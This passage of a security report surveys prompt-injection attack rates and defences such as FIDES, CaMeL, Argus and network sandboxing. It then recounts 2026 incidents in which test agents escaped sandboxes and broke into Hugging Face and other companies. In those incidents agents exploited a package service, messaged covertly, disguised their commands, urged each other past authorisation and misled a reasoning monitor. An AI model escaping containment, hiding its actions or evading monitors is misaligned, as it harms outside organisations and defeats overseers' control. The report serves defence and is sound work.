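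### Why a low rate may not be enough

A small chance of success per attempt adds up over repeated attempts, as it did in the OMNI-LEAK experiments. If attempts on Gemini 4 Carbon were independent and each succeeded 2.4% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.976^100, or about 91%. The chance would pass 50% after 29 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
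|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.4% | 22% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.5% row roughly describes Gemini 4 Carbon if FrontierBreach counted an attack as successful when it worked in one of five runs. The model's chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts would then be about 39% instead of 91%. To keep that chance at 1%, a model would have to resist all but one attack in 10,000.

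Sending an agent 100 emails costs very little, so these numbers of attempts are realistic, but it is unrealistic to assume that the attempts are independent. A model that refuses a message once will probably refuse it again, so sending the same message 100 times may achieve nothing.

Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 2.4% means that attacks succeeded in five of 210 runs. If the runs covered 42 cases, with five runs each, one case could have worked every time, or five cases could have worked once each. In the first situation, an attacker who used the message that worked would rarely need a second attempt, while an attacker who used the others might never succeed.

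Attackers can also improve their odds by changing the wording after an attempt fails. In one of Rahman and Kim's experiments, different wordings of the same attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. The chance that at least one would work was 82% with two wordings and 96% with three. Treating each attempt as an independent 52% chance would give only 77% and 89%, because it ignores the benefit of switching wordings.

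Failed attempts may appear in a log and lead an operator to block the sender, and a developer may fix the weakness before the attacker finds a message that works. But attackers can avoid much of this risk by testing messages on their own account with the same model, so the first message a victim receives may be the result of hundreds of earlier attempts.

Attack success can also be correlated across victims. If 100 companies use the same model with the same safeguards, a message that works against one may work against many. The 91% figure therefore illustrates how small risks accumulate and is not a forecast for any company.

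### Whether better models will solve the problem

There is good evidence that better models will stop most attacks of the kind now on the web. Nearly all the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found is an instruction to the model to abandon its task, and most of it is based on a few dozen templates. Developers can train models to resist such familiar text, and the closed models in that study followed it in only five of 800 trials.

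Recent models also do much better against attacks designed to succeed. In FrontierBreach, the attack success rate fell from 33.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. Even an imperfect model can change criminals' behaviour. If fooling an agent takes weeks of work and fooling an employee takes one email, most criminals will choose the employee. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would be harder to deceive than a person.

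Progress is uneven, however, so a company that upgrades to a more capable model cannot assume that it will also be more resistant to attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in 50.0% of FrontierBreach runs, compared with 31.4% for the earlier Kimi K3, a difference larger than the margins of error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored the same as Claude Opus 5.

The more serious objection is that attackers change their methods when models improve. A test with fixed attacks measures resistance to older methods, which developers can train against. A contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan comes closer to how attackers and defenders compete in practice. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user.

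Participants in the contest succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, which suggests that the models have more than a few weaknesses, because otherwise new successes should have become harder to find.

Those models are now about a year old, and Google's models have since gone from last place in Gray Swan's contest to first in FrontierBreach. Gray Swan's results don't show how newer models would do against the same people. PromptArmor still found attacks that worked on Gemini 4 Carbon. Attackers also gain more from fooling an agent as companies give it more work and access, so criminals who have little reason to put weeks of effort into an attack today may have more reason later.

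The two arguments are partly about different attackers. Better models can make mass attacks unprofitable while a determined attacker with one valuable target still succeeds. Tests could settle the disagreement by showing that skilled people, free to adapt and given many attempts, almost never succeed against a current model. FrontierBreach and OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Sol do not show this, since both record failures in more than 2% of tests.

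A 2% failure rate may be tolerable for an assistant that can only summarize public pages, but not for one that can read a company's contracts and send email.

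## Keeping outside content away from private data and actions

When planted text deceives a model, the harm depends on what the agent can do next. Some defences make deception less likely, while others limit the harm, for example by blocking the agent from publishing anything once it has read a private file. Since 2025, advice from vendors and governments has put more weight on limiting the harm.

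### From detecting attacks to limiting their effects

In July 2025, Microsoft described three layers of defence against indirect prompt injection: preventing it, detecting it and limiting its impact. It also distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

To prevent attacks, Microsoft uses carefully written standing instructions and a technique called Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it in a form the model can decode. To detect attacks, Microsoft uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. All these defences are probabilistic, and Microsoft considers guaranteed detection an unsolved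 research problem.

Microsoft designed the third layer on the assumption that some attacks will get through. Administrators can stop Copilot from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels, Microsoft's software blocks known ways of sending data out, and users must approve some actions. Microsoft compares this to the way developers deal with memory errors in ordinary software, where they expect some errors to remain and make them hard to exploit.

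OpenAI made a similar argument in March 2026, comparing an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie or make threats to get money. The employer trains the employee, but also uses software that limits refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to place the same controls on an agent that they would place on a person in its position. ChatGPT's check on web addresses is one such control.

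The comparison is imperfect because an agent can work much faster than a person. An agent might issue thousands of refunds in an afternoon, so the company would need to cap the total as well as each refund.

Google doesn't expect a permanent solution either. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a cycle in which Google collects new attacks, generates variants of them and uses the results to retrain its defences. Google also has fixed rules that require user confirmation, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools an agent can use in sequence. It can change these rules through a central policy engine faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates.

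### Labelling data by trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels data by trust and secrecy, and blocks actions that would move it to places its label doesn't allow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this older security technique to agents in a Microsoft research system called FIDES. Software outside the model attaches the labels, tracks them and checks them before each tool call.

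The simplest version labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label from each pair. A summary of a trusted private file and an untrusted public page is therefore untrusted and private.

A secrecy label can also list the people who may read something. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

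{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES uses two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can apply either rule or both to each tool.

Suppose a bicycle shop asks an agent to compare a supplier's web page with the shop's private price list. The agent then tries to post a message on the supplier's public forum:

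| Step | Trust label of the agent's context | Secrecy label of the agent's context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted | Public | Allowed |
| The agent reads the supplier's page | Untrusted | Public | Allowed |
| The agent reads the price list | Untrusted | Private | Allowed |
| The agent tries to post on the forum | Untrusted | Private | Refused |

The software blocks the post because the forum's readers aren't allowed to see the price list. It doesn't need to find a planted instruction on the page, so rewording the instruction would not help an attacker.

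The main objection is that labels can block legitimate work. The software would also block a harmless question about the supplier's opening hours, because it cannot determine which parts of the model's context were used. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too cautious and mention research that tries to identify which inputs influenced an answer, but FIDES does not use it.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

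If an agent read every email directly, one message from a stranger would make the rest of its session untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, a named place in the software's memory. The model that plans the task receives only the variable's name. A second model can read the text but has no tools. This design builds on Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" proposal.

For example, a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model requests the emails and receives only the name of the variable that holds them. It has the second model write a summary, which is stored in another variable, and then calls the message tool to send that summary to the colleague. An instruction planted in an email might produce a false or empty summary, but it can't change the recipient because the planning model never reads it.

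Some tasks depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested in the emails, the planning model has to be told whether there is a request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which gives an outsider at most one bit of influence over the plan. A company may accept that risk, although a stranger could still cause an unwanted calendar entry. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because most tasks did not need it.

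Their security guarantee covers direct transfers of data, but not information that an outsider can infer from the order of an agent's tool calls. This weakness is similar to the one behind ZombieAgent. Preventing such inferences would mean refusing many ordinary actions after the agent had read anything private.

### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. After the researchers removed cases that had been scored incorrectly, they counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent. Removing the tools that a task did not need reduced this to 20.

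No attack succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. Without them, 21 did. The basic agent also stopped every attack once it had the same checks, so the checks provided the security. Hiding text in variables mainly helped the agent complete more work under those checks:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
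| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

In tests without attacks, FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's, partly because GPT-4o had difficulty using variables. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

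The rules themselves caused other failures. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The file is untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, but a customer who wanted a bill paid would still consider it a failure.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labelled the comments in its customer records as trusted, the software could let an instruction planted there trigger an action. The researchers also did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as by making a summary misleading.

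### FIDES in Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts reports on GitHub. A stranger's report tricks the agent into opening a private file and trying to post its contents in a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but either blocks the comment or leaves the decision to a person. A separate rule stops the agent from changing project files after it reads the report.

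In Microsoft's example settings, the comment tool checks only whether the context is private, so planted text could still make the agent post a false comment that reveals nothing secret. To prevent this, a developer would have to give the comment tool the same trust rule as the tool that changes files.

Developers also have to label each source of data. The framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting to label a mail tool would remove both protections without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled data as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more work until they added the labels.

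Once untrusted text enters the main model's context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text. By default, the framework hides such text from the main model and sends it to a second one. This protects the main model but requires another model call, and the agent has to work from summaries instead of the original text.

### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, also separates planning from reading, but it fixes the plan first. A planning model writes the plan as a short program based on the user's request, before seeing any tool output. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an interpreter then runs the plan and calls the tools. A second model extracts information from outside content, and the interpreter stores each result with tags used to decide where it may go.

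Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a contract to the lawyer named in meeting notes. The program looks up the lawyer's address in the notes and sends the contract there. Text planted in the notes cannot add a step that deletes the contract, but it can replace the address with an attacker's. Fixing the plan in advance does not prevent this, because the plan is to use whatever address the notes contain.

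The tags deal with this second problem. Before sending the contract, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy can stop the interpreter from sending a private document to an address that came from notes outsiders can edit.

But many tasks can't be planned in advance. An agent asked to find out why a program crashes may have to read an error message before it can decide which file to open. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what its tools return, whereas FIDES can reveal a variable to the planning model and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

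CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, because the planning model has to write code that reads the output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that two benchmarks lacked these descriptions and that the researchers had to add them. They consider this a modest, one-time job. It would be more work for people who often connect their agents to new MCP servers.

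According to Kolluri and colleagues, deterministic defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. If each task counts equally, the FIDES results show a loss of about 30 percentage points, which fits this figure.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence, with newer models. Across nine combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, compared with up to 50.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence. Depending on the model and defence, the protected agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of tasks when there was no attack, while undefended Gemini completed 63.2%.

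Some of the remaining successes may be scoring errors. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none had actually succeeded.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Singapore Management University that sets an agent's limits before a task begins but does not fix its plan. The system uses the user's request to draw up rules about which tools, files and websites the agent may use. The user confirms the rules before the agent calls any tool, and software then checks every call against them.

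In tests with instructions planted in web pages and other retrieved content, ClawGuard raised the share of attacks that failed from at least 92.78% to 100%. With instructions planted in skills, the add-on packages that some agents install, the average share that failed rose from 56.67% to 86.67%, so about one attack in eight still worked. A planted instruction may call for an action that the rules permit, and ClawGuard relies on a language model to judge whether a new skill is safe.

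### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A developer can also reduce the risk without labels or a special planning system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under human supervision or have another reliable check on its actions. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the rule's third property includes changing data as well as sending it, so the rule also covers agents that can delete files but not send data.

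Meta gives the example of an assistant that reads a user's mail and sends replies. The developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, take away its access to private data, or have a person check each draft to an untrusted recipient. Any of these would stop a stranger's email from making the assistant forward the inbox, but would also remove something a user might want.

An agent's permissions can sometimes change during a task. For example, it could research a question on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens company files. It must not regain web access after that, because it could send out what it had read in the files.

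The rule is simple enough to apply in a design meeting, but designers can easily misjudge which properties an agent has. The bicycle shop might count its customer database only as private data, although the database also contains comments from strangers. An agent that read the database and sent email would have all three properties. Starting a new session does not help if the agent carries planted text over in its memory.

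Meta warns that agents that satisfy the rule can still make mistakes, spread spam or give misleading answers. It also concedes that some useful agents do not fit the rule well, especially those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

An agent may need private data, but it rarely needs all the data its user can open. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, applies this to individual tasks as well as whole systems.

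In one of its examples, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire and tries to renew it. The company may allow payments to that supplier, and the amount may be within the agent's limit. But the renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. A spending limit would not stop the renewal, so the agent also needs permissions limited to processing invoices.

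OpenAI recommends giving the agent short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one resource. It also recommends keeping longer-lived credentials outside the model's context, so planted text cannot make the model reveal them.

In the Drift breach, intruders used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been much less useful to someone who had copied them once. Expiry would have helped less if the intruders had kept their access to Drift's systems and could have collected new tokens. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid, and that cancelling a token may not stop work already under way. A security team therefore has to stop the agent and cancel its tokens.

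David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to read the company's contracts, so an agent reading that email should not be able to read them either. The rule would have blocked many of the attacks on workplace assistants, but it would also prevent an agent from using an internal document to answer a customer's question.

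Companies may grant broad access to avoid the work of maintaining narrow permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviewed these permissions only when it installed the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs show these only as actions by a trusted agent.

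Permissions can also be too tight. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work may drive employees to tools their company does not supervise. It suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and adding access once there is evidence that the limits work. Even well-chosen permissions cannot prevent misuse of the access a task needs, such as access to customer records for an agent that answers complaints.

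### Human approval

When a rule would block useful work, most of these systems ask a person. FIDES in Agent Framework can turn a refusal into an approval request, and Meta requires supervision for agents that have all three properties. Microsoft's design guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes human review as the last line of defence.

People who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading, as users of Claude Desktop did when they chose "Always Allow". Costa and colleagues add that attackers can deceive the person approving an action. If approval is the only protection, a busy employee may have to spot in a few seconds an attack that the model and its filters missed.

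Labels can reduce the number of requests for human approval, because the software needs approval only for actions that it cannot show to be safe. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of task completion leave out this benefit, because the comparison is often between a protected agent that gets no human help and an unprotected one whose actions all go ahead. In practice, a company would probably require approval for each consequential action by the unprotected agent.

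Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals that agents needed for the tasks they completed. On AgentDojo, basic labelling reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the security rules into account when planning, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

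Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of an action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted too.

The experiments measured how many approvals an agent needs, on the assumption that a person would grant them. They included no attacks or human reviewers, so they cannot show whether people make better decisions when they see fewer requests.

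OpenAI recommends that approval requests show reviewers what an action will do, what it will affect and where data will go, because reviewers learn little from the name of a familiar service. The request in Agent Framework shows the tool and the label that caused the refusal. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and has asked for ideas for explaining them better.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the agent makes that decision, planted text may cause it to conclude that no approval is needed. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since an attacker could use one to hide evidence.

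### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection could lead to a wave of breaches like the one that followed SQL injection. David C, writing for the centre, says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had adequate protection. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

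David C considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous if it leads developers to expect a cure like parameterised queries. David C advises them to rely on fixed limits outside the model and to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language model applications. It later published a separate list for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that this list introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond least privilege. For example, a company could let an agent issue refunds but require it to ask before each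 one.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest first considering whether a simpler system could do the work, or whether the task is needed. They advise organisations that use agents to start small, replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job ends, and expand access gradually.

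The agencies' advice is much stricter than current commercial practice. Companies buy Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce largely to work with internal mail and customer records, which many organisations would call sensitive. A company that followed the advice literally could not use these products for much of what they are sold to do. In their guidance, the vendors generally accept such uses and recommend controls around them.

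The agencies list dozens of measures, from filters for planted instructions to strict limits on permissions, but give no figures for how well each works, so a company with a small security team would have to decide for itself which to adopt first. The FIDES tests support starting with fixed checks on what an agent can do.

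## Restricting an agent's network access

A check on tool calls covers only the actions that pass through it. A coding agent that can run commands may start another program, which can send web requests without making a tool call. Network controls apply to every program in the sandbox, whatever caused the request.

### What each network control stops

The strictest control is a sandbox with no internet connection. An agent inside may still obey an instruction planted in a file, but it can't send anything to the attacker. It can still delete files in the sandbox or write harmful code that a developer later copies out. Without a connection, the agent can't install a missing software package or look up current documentation, so many operators allow some connections.

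They can do this with an outbound proxy, which handles every request leaving the sandbox and blocks requests to any destination not on an allowlist. A firewall has to block all other ways out, because a program that can connect directly can bypass the proxy.

An allowed service that accepts uploads can still receive stolen data, because the allowlist covers every account on that service. Suppose a company lets its coding agent use the file-hosting service where it keeps its documents. An attacker can open an account there too, and a planted instruction can make the agent upload a private file to that account. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so the proxy can detect only a connection to an approved site unless it decrypts the traffic. For a similar reason, the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent failed to stop stolen credentials from leaving through GitHub itself. Operators can reduce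 the risk by permitting only downloads, or by keeping copies of the packages an agent needs on an internal server.

Domain name lookups need their own control because a web proxy can't inspect lookups that the sandbox sends elsewhere. SalesBleed sent customer data out inside domain names. An operator can let the proxy look up the names of approved sites and stop the sandbox from looking up any others.

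Separate credentials limit what an agent can do at the sites it reaches. Each agent gets its own account with limited permissions, instead of its user's login or a key shared with other agents. The account's key can also stay outside the sandbox, where the proxy adds it to approved requests. The agent can then use the service but can't copy the key.

A request log helps an operator find out where data went and which agent sent it, though it doesn't block requests by itself. The proxy should write the log, since an agent that controls its own machine could alter a log stored there.

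### Coding-agent sandboxes and Lockdown Mode

Coding agents need the internet mostly to install packages. Codex works offline by default, which is safer than the filtered connection GitHub gives its Copilot agent, but a task that turns out to need a package that isn't installed will fail unless the developer has allowed internet access.

Anthropic sets stricter rules for organisations that test its unreleased models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the default as a sandbox that can connect only to the model, with the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. Anthropic also blocks all outbound traffic from its own computing clusters by default.

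ChatGPT has a setting called Lockdown Mode, unrelated to GitHub's setting of the same name. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise plans on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts on 4 June. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) explains that the mode disables certain tools deterministically, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

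Users give up a lot of functionality in return. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode limits or turns off live web access, images in responses and Deep Research, among other features. Attackers could use each of these to send data out, as the early image leaks and ShadowLeak showed.

Lockdown Mode does not stop planted instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI warns on its help page, which Willison (2026) quotes approvingly, that they can arrive in a cached web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. A lawyer who uses the mode to summarize a contract is better protected against a leak, but text hidden in the contract could still distort the summary.

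### Argus, a defence in the operating system

Every program needs permission from the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar et al., 2026) describes Argus, a Linux system that enforces limits when an agent makes these requests. An operator can attach Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

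Argus works out from the user's request which files and sites the task needs. If the user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the agent may change files in the project and contact a package site on the operator's allowlist. An upload to an unfamiliar site must wait while Argus checks it. Argus applies fixed rules to the clear cases and uses a separate language model for the rest.

Argus also addresses the problem of allowed services that accept uploads. It marks any program that has read a sensitive file, such as a password store, and passes the mark on to other programs that receive the data. The allowlist no longer applies to a marked program, which can connect only to destinations that the user named or the language model approves.

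When Argus refuses an action, it blocks only that command, and the agent can try another way to finish the task. After ten refusals, Argus ends the session, which limits how many times an agent following a planted instruction can test the rules.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with a coding agent that ran real commands. They wrote 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, and ran each five times with each of four models. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of the five runs. They checked for the file or network event that the attack was supposed to produce, rather than relying on Argus's alerts.

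| Model | Attacks that worked without Argus | Attacks that worked with Argus | False alarms in harmless runs | Tasks completed without Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

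Agents completed almost as many tasks with Argus as without it, but with three of the four models, more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. Argus did best against attacks that ran commands or stole credentials. Attacks through web pages, local files and search results were harder to stop, because reading a file or opening a page looks the same at the kernel level whether the user or an attacker wanted it. With the same three models, only 20% to 46.7% of these attacks failed.

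Most of the attack percentages match whole numbers out of 111 rather than 126, which suggests they leave out one group of 15 scenarios. The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 fits 126, so the figures before and after Argus may not cover exactly the same attacks, but the difference between them is too large for this to explain.

The researchers also compared defences on GPT-5.1. Marking outside text in the prompt had no measurable effect. With CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan in advance, 45.2% of attacks still succeeded and the agent completed 77.0% of tasks. CaMeL stopped far more attacks in AutoDojo's tests, so results for one defence can vary greatly between benchmarks. Kashyap and colleagues designed both Argus and the benchmark, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

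### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, even though no outsider had planted instructions for them to follow. Developers run these tests to measure how well a model can attack computers, and they turn off some safeguards so the results reflect its full abilities.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal package service that connected to the internet to download packages. In July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet through it, which is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF).

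They then broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate most of its agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the package service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents needed only permission to install packages to leave a message, so even a service that an operator allows only for downloads may let agents pass information on.

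Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI attributes the attack largely to agents looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Most already had the required answer but believed the scorer would check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

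These agents influenced one another, although no outsider manipulated them. One agent reasoned that it should not harm Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents refused to take part. Messages from other agents are also outside content, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions in them.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the activity. One of its teams noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they decided to let it continue. After the package service failed in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July,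 four days after Hugging Face made it public.

METR's investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

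Their findings also support keeping logs out of an agent's reach. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The two statements may be about different records, but either way, a log written by a separate proxy would not depend on the transcript.

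### Open connections at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. A fourth incident was found in August, among transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

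| Developer | Network access intended | Network access that existed | Outside systems entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet; packages through an internal service | Internet access through a flaw in that service | Hugging Face, and a few accounts and applications on other services |
| Anthropic | None | An open connection left by a misconfiguration | Systems of several organisations, in four incidents |
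| Meta | None | An open connection left by a misconfiguration | One company |
| Google | None | An open connection left unintentionally | Three companies |

Anthropic's models were told in each test that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model entered systems unrelated to its task, then stopped when it identified them as real.

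In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic instead found biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

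The case for network limits is the same under either explanation, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended. Monitoring the model's reasoning would have been less reliable. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads this reasoning, Mythos 5's claims led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A network log would have recorded connections to outside addresses regardless of the model's reasoning about them.

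Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's incident involved its model Muse Spark. Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent company that tests AI models. Fortune (2026) also names Irregular, which had supplied the environments for Anthropic's tests too.

Google's three incidents happened in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company and that Gemini stopped after detecting that it had entered real companies' systems. Irregular said that the model should not have been able to get online. However, a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side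 expected the tests to run.

Because Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same supplier, one set of weaknesses affected all three developers. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems on its side.

### Verifying that a limit works

Trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the open connections before the tests began. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks like this, or monitoring during the runs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

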